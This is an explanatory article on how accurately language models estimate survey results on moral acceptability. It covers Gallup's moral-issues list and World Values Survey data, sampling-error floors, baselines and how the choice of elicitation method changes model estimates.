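The margin of error for Gallup's moral questions is 5 points, so the floor is about 2.0 points for a practice on which opinion is evenly split. Sampling error is smaller when nearly everyone agrees, so the floor averages about 1.8 points over the 20 practices in the 2026 poll. For Pew's larger survey on divorce, it is about 0.8 points. The true floors are probably somewhat higher, because the margin of error doesn't cover every source of error.

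An average error far below the floor set by sampling error suggests that the model had access to the poll's results. Such a model can repeat the published figures, including their sampling error, and have an error of zero. If a model's average error on Gallup's list were half a point, for example, it would probably have memorized or looked up that particular poll.

Squared errors let a researcher subtract the poll's sampling error. If a model's errors are independent of the poll's, the squared RMSE against the poll is, on average, the model's mean squared error against true opinion plus the poll's mean squared standard error, which is about 5.3 for the 2026 list. A model with an RMSE of 5 against the poll would then have an RMSE of about $\sqrt{25-5.3}\approx 4.4$ points against what Americans actually think.

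### What a model has to beat

An average error of 8 points is hard to judge unless we know how well someone could do without a model. The simplest method is to answer 50% every time, and a better one is to repeat last year's poll.

For birth control, divorce, having a baby outside marriage, gambling, the death penalty and abortion, someone who repeated the figures in Gallup's own review of its 2025 poll as estimates for 2026 would have missed by

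$$\frac{7+1+9+6+4+0}{6}=4.5 \text{ points}$$

on average. Answering 50% would have missed by 12.5.

But these six practices aren't typical. Three of them are among the five on which Gallup found significant falls in 2026, including the largest fall, so they make last year's poll look worse than it was. The next table repeats the exercise for all 20 practices. The 2025 figures for 15 practices come from Gallup's review, and those for the other five come from the report in Baptist Standard. The table also includes an invented rule for someone who knows only which answer is more common. That person would estimate 70% if more people call the practice acceptable than wrong, and 30% otherwise.

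| Rule for estimating the 2026 figures | Mean absolute error | Signed bias | RMSE | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat the 2025 poll | 3.45 | +3.35 | 4.2 | 0.99 |
| 70% or 30%, by the more common answer | 11.75 | +7.15 | 13.4 | 0.84 |
| Always 50% | 16.85 | +5.15 | 21.1 | undefined |

Studies that report only correlations can make estimates look more accurate than they are. Estimates from a rule that distinguishes only two kinds of practice have a correlation of 0.84 with the survey, even though they are off by nearly 12 points on average. The correlation is high because acceptance ranges from 7% for extramarital affairs to 83% for birth control, and almost any sensible guesses over such a wide range correlate well with the survey.

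The error of the 50% rule also depends on the list. It rises from 12.5 to 16.85 points when the list includes practices that almost everyone condemns, such as affairs and cloning humans. An error of 10 points is therefore a better result on the full list than on the six practices.

When last year's poll is used to estimate the 2026 shares, its bias and mean absolute error are nearly equal because nearly all the errors go the same way. Of the 20 shares, 17 fell, two stayed the same and one rose. Americans may have become stricter in general, or the 2026 sample may happen to contain somewhat stricter people. Each question went to about three quarters of the same 1,001 respondents, so an unlucky sample would shift most of the figures together. For the same reason, 20 practices in one poll provide much less evidence about a model's accuracy than 20 independent tests would.

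Much of the 3.45 points is due to chance. Two polls of this kind would have differed by about 2.5 points on average even if opinion had not changed.

Poll results changed less between 2024 and 2025. Gallup's *Adultery, Cloning Still Seen as Most Immoral Behaviors* (2025) describes views as largely stable since 2024, with modest changes only on abortion and changing one's gender. The 2024 figures for 11 practices are in the tables of Gallup (2024), and the figure for gay or lesbian relations is in Gallup's trend data. On these 12 practices, the 2024 and 2025 polls differed by an average of 2.0 points, no more than chance would produce. The 2026 poll differed from the 2025 poll by an average of 2.6 points on the same practices, and from the 2024 poll by 4.1. The fair baseline for a model is the latest poll from before its training cutoff, which would be the 2024 poll for a model whose training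 data ended early in 2025.

A researcher can express the comparison as a skill score:

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\text{MAE of the model}}{\text{MAE of the baseline}}$$

A hypothetical model with an average error of 6 points on the 2026 list has a skill of 0.64 against the 50% rule and −0.74 against last year's poll. Such a model would clearly contain a lot of information about Americans' moral views, but last year's poll would give its user more accurate estimates.

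Copying the 2025 poll figures gives an error of exactly 3.45, so an error of that size doesn't show whether a model knows anything about public opinion beyond what it read in a poll. To show that it knows more, a model needs a lower error, which it might achieve by inferring from other text that acceptance was falling.

A model has little room to beat the baseline on Gallup's list. Perfect knowledge of opinion would reduce the average error from 3.45 to about 1.8 in 2026, and would have barely reduced it in 2025. Practices and populations that no pollster had covered before the training cutoff make a much better test, because the model has no earlier figure to copy. The baseline then has to be cruder, such as the figure for a similar practice or a neighbouring country, or people's guesses when asked the same question. Across the World Values Survey questions in Libovický's study, the mean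 squared difference between countries ranged from 0.009 for the United States and Britain to 0.069 for Germany and Iran. Taking square roots, British averages differ from American ones by about 9% of the length of the scale, and Iranian averages from German ones by about 26%. A model that estimates American answers with a typical error of 9% of the scale is therefore no more accurate than simply using the British results.

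### Groups and whole populations

Researchers often ask models about groups, such as Republicans or young women, and a model can be right about a country while being wrong about every group in it. Gallup found in May 2026 that 49% of Americans considered abortion morally acceptable, as did 18% of Republicans, 49% of independents and 73% of Democrats. A model that answered 49% every time would have no error for the country but an average error of 18 points for the parties. A model that exaggerated the division by answering 8% for Republicans and 83% for Democrats would be 10 points off for each party, but the two errors would roughly cancel in a national total.

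Changes over time can also cancel out across groups. Acceptance of divorce fell by only 1 point between 2025 and 2026, but Gallup reports that it fell by 14 points among independents and rose by 12 among Republicans. An estimate of the 2026 figures based on the 2025 poll would therefore be close for the country but far off for two of the three political groups.

Some of those swings are probably due to chance, because sampling error is much larger for groups than for the whole sample. If a third of the roughly 750 people who answer each question are independents, the margin of error for them is about $5\sqrt{3}\approx 8.7$ points, and a perfect estimate would miss the survey's figure by about 3.5 points on average. Gallup cautions that its figures for age groups vary from survey to survey because the samples are small. Larger surveys reduce this error. The one Gong and colleagues used has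 about 60,000 respondents, or 3,000 on average for each of their 20 groups.

Errors for groups and errors for whole populations need separate averages, because a pooled average describes neither. With 84 questions and 20 groups, as in that study, there are 1,680 group figures, so adding the 84 national figures would leave the groups with 95% of the weight. Each small group would also count as much as a large one. The two kinds of error need different baselines too. For party differences on abortion, the obvious baseline is the national figure, which is off by 18 points, so a model with an average error of 10 captures something about how the parties differ. On Gallup's national figures, an average error of 10 would be nearly three times the error from using last year's poll as the estimate.

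## Does the way of asking change the estimate?

The same model can give very different response distributions for the same question, depending on whether the researcher asks for percentages, samples its answers or reads its token probabilities. When Meister and colleagues tested GPT-4, its stated percentages were 23 points away from the survey results on average, compared with 55 points for its token probabilities. Asking for percentages is more accurate in most of the comparisons below. It is less accurate mainly when the model is small or when nearly everyone in the population agrees.

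### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Meister and colleagues tested five models of the GPT-4 generation on three sets of questions. The first set has 100 questions from Pew's American surveys, chosen because they divide groups such as Democrats and Republicans. The second has 100 questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's Global Attitudes Survey on which countries disagree strongly, including some about moral acceptability. For example, 1% of respondents in Pakistan, 39% in Britain and 67% in Japan called drinking alcohol morally acceptable. The third set asks how likely people are to read each of 235 books.

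The prompts named a group or a country, and some also included survey results for similar questions. The table shows the average total variation distance between the models' estimates and the survey results, in percentage points. The study reports no token probabilities for the two Claude models.

| Model | Stated percentages | 30 answers written in one reply | Token probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
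| Claude Opus | 22.6 | 32.5 | – |
| GPT-4 | 22.9 | 27.8 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 24.4 | 32.8 | 49.5 |
| Claude Haiku | 25.4 | 30.9 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 29.1 | 31.8 | 45.5 |

The token probabilities were less accurate than giving every answer option an equal share, which would have scored 36.3. For every model, the 30 sampled answers also had a larger error than the stated percentages, by 9% for GPT-3.5 and 44% for Claude Opus.

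Some of this gap is just the noise of a small sample. Thirty answers drawn from the survey's own distribution would miss it by 11.5 points on average, as Meister and colleagues calculated. If that error combines with a model's other errors roughly as independent errors do, it would raise GPT-3.5's 29.1 to

$$\sqrt{29.1^2+11.5^2}\approx 31.3$$

which is nearly the 31.8 it scored. For Claude Opus the same calculation gives 25.4, far below the actual 32.5. Noise could explain most of the gap for GPT-3.5, but not for Claude Opus.

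The problem also appears outside surveys, in a test with a biased coin. The researchers told a model the coin's probability of landing heads and asked it to simulate a flip. Its token probabilities for "H" and "T" were far from the stated probability, but it came much closer when it wrote out 30 flips or stated the chance of heads. Since the prompt always included the right answer, a lack of knowledge can't explain the poor token probabilities.

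For GPT-4, the main problem seems to be that the token probabilities are concentrated on one or two options. The researchers flattened them by the amount that best fit the survey results, and the error fell from 55.0 to 27.3 points. That is still larger than the error for the stated percentages, which were not fitted to the survey results. Flattening did little to reduce the error for Llama 3 70B.

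### Tests on larger surveys

Gong and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's direct estimates with 20 persona answers for each of their 84 questions and 20 demographic groups. With both methods, the model wrote a one-sentence justification before answering. The questions come from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study and concern policies on issues such as abortion, guns and healthcare, so respondents were mostly not judging the morality of a practice.

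The direct estimate was closer than the persona answers to the group's response distribution in 1,299 of 1,680 cases (77.3%), and its average answer was closer in 1,222 (72.7%). The persona answers varied far too little, and in many cases all 20 were identical. Their standard deviation was on average 0.423 lower than the respondents', while that of the direct estimates was 0.042 higher.

These figures need care because they are not all on the same scale. For the direct estimates, the average difference between the estimated and actual mean answer is 0.147, and the average normalised earth mover's distance is 0.090. On one scale that would be impossible. If $P_k$ and $Q_k$ are again the running totals of the two distributions, the difference between their means, in steps of the answer scale, is

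$$\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}(P_k-Q_k)\right|\le\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}|P_k-Q_k|$$

and the right-hand side is the earth mover's distance. Dividing both sides by the length of the scale doesn't change which is larger. The paper's appendix explains that the means run from 0 to 1 but gives no formula for the normalised distance, so 0.090 does not translate into 9 percentage points. The standard deviations must have a different scale again, because some differ by 0.591 and a standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 1 cannot exceed 0.5.

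Direct estimates and persona answers can still be compared on the same measure. Persona answers were about twice as far from the survey as direct estimates, with an earth mover's distance 0.107 higher. The mean answer was off by about 15% of the response range for direct estimates and about 25% for persona answers. Even the smaller error would be large for an acceptance share.

The direct estimates were least accurate for conservatives. Compared with moderates, the error in the mean answer was larger by 6.5% of the response range for very conservative groups, 4.6% for conservative groups, 1.3% for very liberal groups and 0.8% for liberal groups. Race and gender made almost no difference to accuracy.

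Direct estimates were also more accurate than sampled answers in tests of other models. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 92 questions from three surveys, including 40 from the World Values Survey. A perfect match scores 100, and the score falls as the normalised earth mover's distance rises. For the strongest model from each of five families, stated percentages scored 80.1 on average and sampled answers 64.0. When the sampled answers came from asking five paraphrases of a question once each, instead of repeating the same wording, the score was 64.1.

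The study's small samples limit how much we can conclude from the gap. The researchers sampled only five answers per question, and even among five real people drawn at random from an evenly divided population, the share would differ from the true share by 19 points on average. The scores also come from the tenth of the questions the researchers held back for testing, or about four of the 40 from the World Values Survey.

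### Why sampled answers agree too much

If 74% of Americans find divorce acceptable, the best guess about any one American is that they do. A model that makes this guess every time is right about 74% of individuals, but a researcher who counts its answers would estimate that 100% of Americans find divorce acceptable.

The same thing happens in a milder form when the model assigns some probability to the other answer. If it gives "acceptable" a probability of 95%, the chance that 20 answers are all "acceptable" is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. A low temperature makes the answers even more uniform, because the software raises each probability to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At 0.7, the setting Kambhatla and colleagues used for repeated sampling, a probability of 74% becomes 82%. A model whose token probabilities exactly matched the 74%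 of people who accept divorce would therefore overstate acceptance by 8 points.

Asking a model to answer as different personas restores some disagreement, since it may answer differently as a Republican than as a Democrat. But people who share a party, age and religion still disagree. A model that gives each persona its group's most common answer would put acceptance of abortion at 0% among Republicans and 100% among Democrats, instead of the 18% and 73% Gallup found.

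Models can also exaggerate a group's distinctive traits. Meister and colleagues found that models answering as Democrats overstated Democrats' interest in books. The models answered "very unlikely to read" 13% of the time and "very likely" 25% of the time, compared with 33% and 12% for real Democrats.

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on personality questionnaires and economic games, and built population distributions from their predictions about individuals. General-purpose models still tended to understate the diversity of human responses, although they predicted the population average better than models trained specially on behavioural data.

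On a yes-or-no question, the share $p$ of answers that call a practice acceptable fixes the standard deviation at $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. So if a model's answers to Gallup's question vary too little, its acceptance share must be wrong. On the World Values Survey's ten-point scale, a model's answers could vary too little and still have the right average, but the share above a cut point could be far off.

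### Base models and assistants

Part of the uniformity comes from post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 Pew questions about economic issues, for the American public as a whole and for six groups.

The researchers sampled from each base model by writing the opening of an interview and letting the model continue with the participant's reply, 100 times for each question. They instructed the post-trained models to answer as a survey participant. Another language model then matched the free-text replies to Pew's answer options. It agreed with a human annotator in 74% of 200 test cases, so some of the measured error comes from the matching. The table gives the average total variation distance in points.

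| Model | Base, stated percentages | Post-trained, stated percentages | Base, sampled answers | Post-trained, sampled answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 14B | 23.6 | 21.3 | 26.3 | 45.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 27.8 | 28.5 | 24.8 | 37.2 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 22.3 | 18.5 | 27.4 | 42.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 14.2 | – | – |

Post-trained models were much worse than base models at producing a realistic range of answers. Their replies to a question were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another, measured by shared word pairs, even though the researchers set the temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety. They also made the differences between groups about twice as large as they really were, while base models made them about 70% as large.

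The base models' sampled answers are still not very accurate. Giving every option an equal share scores 27.1, which is only slightly worse. The sampled answers have a clearer advantage by earth mover's distance, which gives credit for near misses. They score 0.42 to 0.46 steps, compared with 0.58 for equal shares.

Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that post-training creates a single assistant character, who then plays the respondent, so the same character shapes every answer. They also mention the simpler possibility that post-training makes all output less random, and their experiment doesn't distinguish between the two. Which explanation is right matters little to someone using a chatbot, because chatbots are post-trained models and the best result in the table comes from asking such a model for percentages.

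Claude Opus 4.6 was also less accurate about the political right. Its error was 16.4 points for Republicans and 12.4 for Democrats. Gong and colleagues found the same pattern with an older model and a different survey. The gap is wider after adjusting for how hard each group is to estimate. Claude's error was 8.6 points lower than that of an equal split for Republicans and 20.1 points lower for Democrats.

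### Stated percentages can be too even

Models tend to spread their estimates too evenly across the possible answers when they state percentages directly, and too narrowly when the estimates are taken from their token probabilities. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) measured this spread by normalised entropy, which is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if all answers are equally common. On the World Values Survey, human answers averaged 0.77. The token probabilities of three open models averaged between 0.17 and 0.51, and their stated percentages between 0.83 and 0.87.

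If a model splits its percentages too evenly between the answers to a yes-or-no question, its estimate of the share who accept a practice would be too close to 50%. The estimate would be too low for a widely accepted practice such as divorce and too high for a rarely accepted one such as extramarital affairs.

The most common answer according to a model's stated percentages often differs from the one according to its token probabilities. When the prompt named a country, the two differed on 37% of the World Values Survey questions. Neither method was clearly better at identifying the most common human answer. With partial credit for near misses, the three models scored 0.77 to 0.81 by stated percentages and 0.75 to 0.81 by token probabilities. Stated percentages were more similar to the human answers overall because their spread was more realistic. The prompt for the token probabilities may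 have contributed to this difference, since it asked for the answer of "a typical respondent", which encourages the most common answer rather than a random person's.

Overall similarity can be misleading for the same reason. The researchers asked Olmo 3.1 32B for percentages without naming a country, then ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely people's answers there matched the model's percentages. Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly over the options, so nearly even percentages match them well whatever the model has learned about Mongolia.

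| Country | Score of the model's percentages | Score of an equal split | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 0.892 | 0.800 | 0.092 |
| Mongolia | 0.888 | 0.863 | 0.025 |
| Myanmar | 0.767 | 0.750 | 0.017 |

Mongolia looks similar to the United States in the first column, but much closer to Myanmar when measured by the model's advantage over an equal split. A study that ranks countries by similarity needs the comparison with an equal split for the same reason that a study of Gallup's list needs the error of always answering 50%.

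Liu and colleagues respond by mixing the stated percentages with the token probabilities. They choose the weights so that the mixture's top answer is usually the one the model would give if asked to answer for the group. Mongolia drops to tenth place for the same model under this mixture. Across six models and three other sets of questions, agreement with the model's own top answer rose from 71.6% to 95.6%, but the distance from the survey results grew from 28.8 to 33.8 points. The mixture is therefore useful for describing how a model will behave as a simulated respondent, while the stated percentages are better for estimating what people think.

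### Where direct estimates lose

Gong and colleagues found that persona answers were sometimes more accurate than a direct estimate when a group was nearly unanimous. In those cases, the direct estimate allowed for too much disagreement, while the 20 persona answers were identical and almost right. Gallup's list includes practices with similarly lopsided opinion, such as extramarital affairs, which 7% of Americans found acceptable in 2026. A hypothetical model that condemned affairs in every sampled answer would give an estimate of 0% and miss by 7 points, while one that directly estimated 20% would miss by 13. The sampled answers would be closer even though they contain no information about the 7% who disagree.

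Small models are another exception. For Olmo 3 7B, sampled answers from the base model had a lower error than the stated percentages of either version. Kambhatla and colleagues found a similar pattern with the older OLMo 2 7B on Pew questions, where sampled answers scored higher (72.3) than stated percentages (65.4). Writing a coherent set of percentages is probably harder for a small model than answering a question.

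A researcher can partly predict where a direct estimate will be poor. Gong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the size of GPT-4o-mini's errors, using only the text of the question, the demographic group and the version of the prompt. On questions left out of the fitting, the statistical model explained 53% of the variation in earth mover's distance and 69% of the variation in the error in the spread. It explained only 27% of the variation in the error in the mean answer, which matters most for an acceptance share. For persona answers, its predictions were worse than assuming the average error every time.

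Such a prediction could tell a pollster which questions still need human respondents. It doesn't give the direction of the error in the mean, so it can't be used to correct the estimate. Fitting it also requires survey results for many similar questions, and a list of 20 moral practices might be too short. The test used held-out questions from the same survey.

### Changes to the prompt

Asking the model to reason before it answers has mixed effects. In Gong and colleagues' study, a one-sentence justification made the spread of direct estimates slightly more realistic but their mean slightly less accurate. Reminding the model that the distribution need not be symmetric or use every option made the mean slightly less accurate without improving the spread.

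The effects were larger in Kambhatla and colleagues' tests. On the Pew questions, when the prompt named no group, reasoning raised the score of OLMo 2 7B's stated percentages from 65.4 to 85.2 but slightly lowered Claude 3.5's, from 91.7 to 89.9. When the prompt named a group, reasoning lowered Claude's score from 91.9 to 80.3. The researchers noticed that Claude's reasoning could exaggerate a real difference. For example, the reasoning would mention that men report more confidence in their scientific knowledge than women, and the resulting distribution would be more lopsided than the survey's. Asking a strong model to reason first may therefore make its estimate of what Republicans or young women find acceptable less accurate. These are 2024 models, though, and many current ones reason before answering by default.

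Naming the group raised the average score of stated percentages only slightly, from 80.1 to 81.1, even though the survey figures were for that group in both cases.

The order of the answer options is mainly a problem for estimates based on token probabilities. Grief-Albert and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which models favoured options because of their position or letter. They saw signs of this in their tests of the Qwen3 14B base model, whose token probabilities were hardly more accurate than an equal split across the options, and they switched to free-text answers to avoid it. A direct estimate seems less affected because the model has to give a figure for every option, but that is a guess. A researcher can check this by reversing the options and comparing the two estimates.

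Little evidence exists on whether naming the survey and its year improves the estimate. The Pew data in Grief-Albert and colleagues' study date from September 2019, while the models' training text extends into 2024 and 2025. The instructions printed in the paper for post-trained models don't mention the survey or the date, and the researchers acknowledge they don't know which period the estimates describe. Some of the measured error may therefore reflect real changes in opinion since 2019.

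### Supplying known survey results

A researcher who already has some survey results can put them in the prompt. Meister and colleagues gave models a group's actual response distributions for the five questions most similar to the one being asked. For every model except GPT-3.5, this produced more accurate sampled answers than only naming the group, and it greatly reduced the models' exaggeration of Democrats' interest in books.

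Kambhatla and colleagues instead used five randomly chosen results as examples. When the prompt named no group, the examples raised the average score of stated percentages on all three surveys, for instance from 83.5 to 88.0 on the Pew questions. When the prompt named a group, the score fell on two of the three. Similar questions may make better examples than random ones, but the two studies differ in too many ways to settle this.

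Researchers can also use known survey results to correct an estimate after the model has given it. Kambhatla and colleagues fitted a rule that converts the share a model gives for an answer into the share the survey found. If a model's 60% typically corresponds to 45% in the survey, the rule changes the next 60% to 45%. The researcher then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. Correction improved the score in 94.8% of the combinations of survey, model and method, by 16.3 points on average. One to ten known results were usually enough.

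Most of this gain came from the methods that had scored lowest. Without group names in the prompt, the average score rose from 64.0 to 84.6 for sampled answers and from 80.1 to 85.1 for stated percentages. Claude 3.5's score for stated percentages on the Pew questions stayed at 91.7.

Some of the improvement may also be unrelated to the information in the models' answers. On the World Values Survey questions, 9 of the 15 corrected scores without group names are exactly 80.3, across four different models and all three methods. Most likely, the fitted rule gave every answer the same value regardless of the model's figures, which becomes an equal split after rescaling. An equal split scored 0.80 for the United States in Liu and colleagues' study of the same survey, so a score of about 80 is plausible. If so, the correction mostly replaced overconfident answers with an uninformative equal split.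 A correction for moral acceptance should therefore have to outperform both an equal split and an estimate that uses the known results without any model.

The same applies to examples in the prompt. A model given Gallup's figures for divorce, gambling and birth control may accurately estimate the share of people who accept having a baby outside marriage, but a person who averaged those three figures might also come close.

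## How close do the estimates come to the surveys?

When the prompt names a country, a model's direct estimates miss the survey figures by roughly 8 to 16 percentage points on average. That range comes from questions about family life and social values in general, and most of the models tested date from 2024 and 2025. No one seems to have published a test of a current model on Gallup's list that reports the errors in percentage points, so the typical error for divorce, gambling or abortion in Gallup's wording is unknown.

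The existing evidence that comes closest to such a test is a study of World Values Survey questions about what people consider justifiable. Direct estimates for wider sets of questions, from that survey and from a survey of family values, come next. Studies that correlate models' scores with country averages use the right moral questions but don't have the models estimate percentages, and the policy polls that Gong and colleagues used rarely include questions about whether a practice is moral.

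### A test on the moral questions themselves

The prompts in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) are almost ideal for comparing a model's estimates with survey results. One begins "Consider adults living in Argentina in 2017", gives the World Values Survey question word for word, and names homosexuality as the action to judge. The model must then state the probability that a member of this population chooses each of the ten points on the scale. Another item covers abortion in the same way.

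Such a prompt leaves only the cut point unspecified, and the researcher can calculate the acceptance share for every cut point from the same reply.

The study, which is about cultural change within countries, concluded that the models represented differences between countries accurately but were unreliable about changes over time. Moral acceptance can fall by several points in a year, as Gallup's 2026 poll showed, so a model could place the United States correctly among other countries and still give a figure from the wrong year.

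### Turning a distance into percentage points

Other studies of direct estimates mostly report the normalised earth mover's distance, $D$, or a similarity score, $1-D$. A scale with $K$ answers can be cut into "acceptable" and "not acceptable" at $K-1$ places. At each cut $k$, the absolute error in the acceptance share is $|P_k-Q_k|$, the gap between the survey's and the model's running totals, and $D$ is the average of these errors over all the cuts.

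If the cut point is $k+1$, the survey's acceptance share is $1-P_k$ and the model's is $1-Q_k$. The model's error is therefore $|P_k-Q_k|$, and $D$ is the average of this error over all possible cut points. A similarity score of 0.90 means the model's acceptance share is off by 10 percentage points on average.

The error at a single cut point can be very different from $D$. In the earlier example of a model that puts everyone at 6 when they all chose 5, $D$ is only 11 points, but the acceptance share is off by 100 points at a cut point of 6 and correct at the other eight. A question with only two answers has one cut point, so $D$ is the error at that point.

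### Family values in 32 countries

Dillion and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B on the family values module of the International Social Survey Programme, which surveys random samples of at least 1,000 adults in each country. The main analysis covers 36 fixed-choice questions about family and gender roles. The researchers asked the models for a country's average answer or for the share of people who chose each option.

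GPT-4.1's estimated averages had a correlation of 0.60 with the survey averages across 1,151 combinations of country and question. When the researchers pooled the 32 countries into one sample and asked the model to estimate that sample's averages, the correlation across the 36 questions was 0.68. Llama's correlations were lower, at 0.50 by country and 0.52 for the pooled sample. But its country estimates were slightly closer to the survey averages, with a mean squared error of 0.34, compared with 0.43 for GPT-4.1.

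To judge these errors we need a baseline, and we can work one out from the paper's other figures. Let $\sigma_m$ be the standard deviation of the model's estimates and $\sigma_h$ that of the human averages. Then

$$\text{MSE}=\text{bias}^2+\sigma_m^2+\sigma_h^2-2r\sigma_m\sigma_h$$

The reported regression slopes are consistent with the other figures if each slope measures how much the human average rises when the estimate rises by one point, which makes it equal to $r\sigma_h/\sigma_m$. For GPT-4.1, the slope is 0.49 and the bias is 0.07, and solving for $\sigma_h^2$ gives about 0.41. Llama's figures give 0.40. The two values should be close because the human answers are the same for both models.

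Answering every question in every country with the overall human average of 2.86 would give a mean squared error of about 0.41. GPT-4.1 did no better, and Llama did only a little better. For the pooled sample, the same answer would give an error of about 0.23, compared with 0.25 for GPT-4.1 and 0.23 for Llama.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because the constant answer uses the true overall average. GPT-4.1's estimates also contain real information, as the correlation shows. They simply vary too much, with a standard deviation of about 0.79 when the human averages have one of 0.64. A researcher who had enough survey results to shrink the estimates towards the overall average could reduce the error to

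$$\sigma_h^2(1-r^2)\approx 0.41\times(1-0.36)\approx 0.26$$

A correlation of 0.60 is therefore compatible with estimates that are no more accurate, as they stand, than the same number repeated 1,151 times.

### Percentages work better than averages

The models did better when the researchers asked for percentages. The study compared six ways of obtaining a response distribution. In one, the model estimated the average and standard deviation, and the researchers drew a bell curve with those values, cut off at the ends of the answer scale. In another, the model also estimated how lopsided the distribution was and whether it had two peaks. A hybrid method averaged the bell curve with the percentages the model gave.

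The table shows the errors for the pooled sample of 32 countries, in percentage points. The study used persona prompting only with Llama.

| Method | GPT-4.1: total variation distance | GPT-4.1: average error over cut points | Llama: total variation distance | Llama: average error over cut points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated percentages | 13 | 6 | 24 | 12 |
| Hybrid | 17 | 6 | 25 | 10 |
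| Average and standard deviation | 27 | 9 | 30 | 11 |
| Detailed description of the shape | 28 | 10 | 35 | 13 |
| Persona prompting | – | – | 37 | 14 |
| Repeated sampling | 52 | 20 | 55 | 21 |

GPT-4.1 assigned about one in eight respondents to the wrong answer when it stated percentages, and more than half when it was sampled repeatedly. Asking for more detail about the shape of the distribution didn't improve either model's estimates.

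Asking a model what percentage of people chose each answer probably also gives a more accurate average than asking for the average directly. For GPT-4.1, the earth mover's distance between the estimated and actual percentages was 0.28 steps on the answer scale, and the error in an average calculated from those percentages can't be larger than that. When GPT-4.1 stated averages directly, their root mean squared error was 0.50, which usually means a typical error of about 0.4.

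The errors are larger for individual countries than for the pooled sample. With the best method for each country, GPT-4.1's average error over cut points ranges from 8 points in countries such as the United States, Italy and India to 14 points in Japan. The average over the 32 countries is about 10 points for GPT-4.1 and about 12 for Llama. These figures slightly understate the error a user should expect, because the researchers picked the best method for each country after seeing the results, while a user would have to choose in advance. The hybrid method would be a reasonable choice, as it was best in 21 countries for GPT-4.1 and 26 for Llama.

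A model that estimates a population's average answers accurately may still predict individuals' answers poorly. With persona prompting, in which Llama answered as individual participants, its answers had a correlation of only 0.28 with what those people had said. Of the 32 countries, India had the lowest error when Llama estimated average answers and the highest when it predicted individuals' answers.

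### Moral scenarios rated by Americans

The correlations are much higher in the other half of Dillion and colleagues' study, but they measure something else. In that half, 727 Americans, recruited online and matched to the population by ethnicity, gender and age, rated 144 short scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). Half the scenarios came from earlier studies, and the rest were new versions with a changed meaning, for example in how much harm someone caused or whether they intended it.

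Four models rated the same scenarios, and their ratings correlated with the average human rating at 0.93 (GPT-3.5) to 0.97 (GPT-5). The models were giving their own ratings, however, so these correlations don't measure their knowledge of what Americans think. With the family values prompts, the models estimated the public's answers, so the 0.60 is the relevant figure for an acceptance share.

The two halves of the study differ in topic, population and answer scale, so their results do not show that models lose a third of their accuracy when they estimate other people's views. The halves also differ in range, and a high correlation is easy to get on a list that includes both cruelty and kindness.

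Even for verdicts, GPT-5 had the highest correlation with people's ratings but larger errors than Qwen3 32B, a smaller open model. Their mean squared errors were 1.00 and 0.57, which correspond to typical errors of 1.0 and 0.75 points on a scale eight points long. Sampling error explains little of this. The averages of two random halves of the human raters differed by 0.23 points, which implies that the full sample's average is off by only about 0.12.

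The models in the study also estimated how Americans had rated each scenario. The table gives the total variation distance, in points, between the estimated and actual distributions over the nine possible ratings.

| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated percentages | 47 | 38 | 27 | 55 |
| Hybrid | 35 | 31 | 27 | 39 |
| Average and standard deviation | 32 | 34 | 30 | 37 |
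| Detailed description of the shape | 46 | 46 | 40 | 43 |
| Repeated sampling | 65 | 61 | 54 | 63 |

Stated percentages became much more accurate from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, while the accuracy of the bell curve based on an average and a standard deviation hardly changed. The two older GPT models seem to have estimated the average and the spread fairly well but had trouble producing nine percentages that matched them. Qwen3 32B had the same trouble. It produced usable percentages for only 81 of the 144 scenarios, and on the 73 scenarios where every method worked, its percentages were still the least accurate of the four alternatives to repeated sampling.

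GPT-5's estimates were off by 31 points for the new scenarios, which implies an error of about 23 points for the old ones. People disagreed about equally on both sets, so disagreement probably doesn't explain the larger error. GPT-5's training data may have included some of the old scenarios or discussions of them. If so, the 31-point error is a better guide to how accurate its estimates would be for practices that no one has polled.

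### The World Values Survey by country, language and period

Liu and colleagues (2025) asked eight models for percentages on 144 World Values Survey questions and compared the replies with survey answers from 66 countries and regions. The questions cover politics, religion and other subjects as well as ethics. GPT-5 had the highest average similarity score, 0.8621, which means its acceptance shares would be off by about 14 points on average.

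That figure comes from the prompt that names no country, so the researchers compared the same set of percentages for each question with every country's survey results. A low score for Egypt doesn't measure how well GPT-5 would estimate Egyptian opinion if asked for it.

The study did name the country in a second experiment, which covered ten countries. The next table converts the results for Germany and China into average errors over cut points.

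| Prompt | Germany: GPT-5 | Germany: average of eight models | China: GPT-5 | China: average of eight models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English, no country named | 11.7 | 15.9 | 16.5 | 18.8 |
| English, country named | 8.7 | 13.9 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Local language, country named | 8.7 | 12.3 | 10.2 | 14.1 |
| Local language, country named, five survey results supplied | 7.8 | 11.0 | 9.6 | 12.3 |

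Naming the country in an English prompt reduced GPT-5's error for China by 6 points. Translating the prompt into Chinese or German as well helped the average model by about 2 points but made almost no difference to GPT-5, the strongest model. The paper still recommends prompting in the local language because this improved the score in more than 82% of 240 comparisons.

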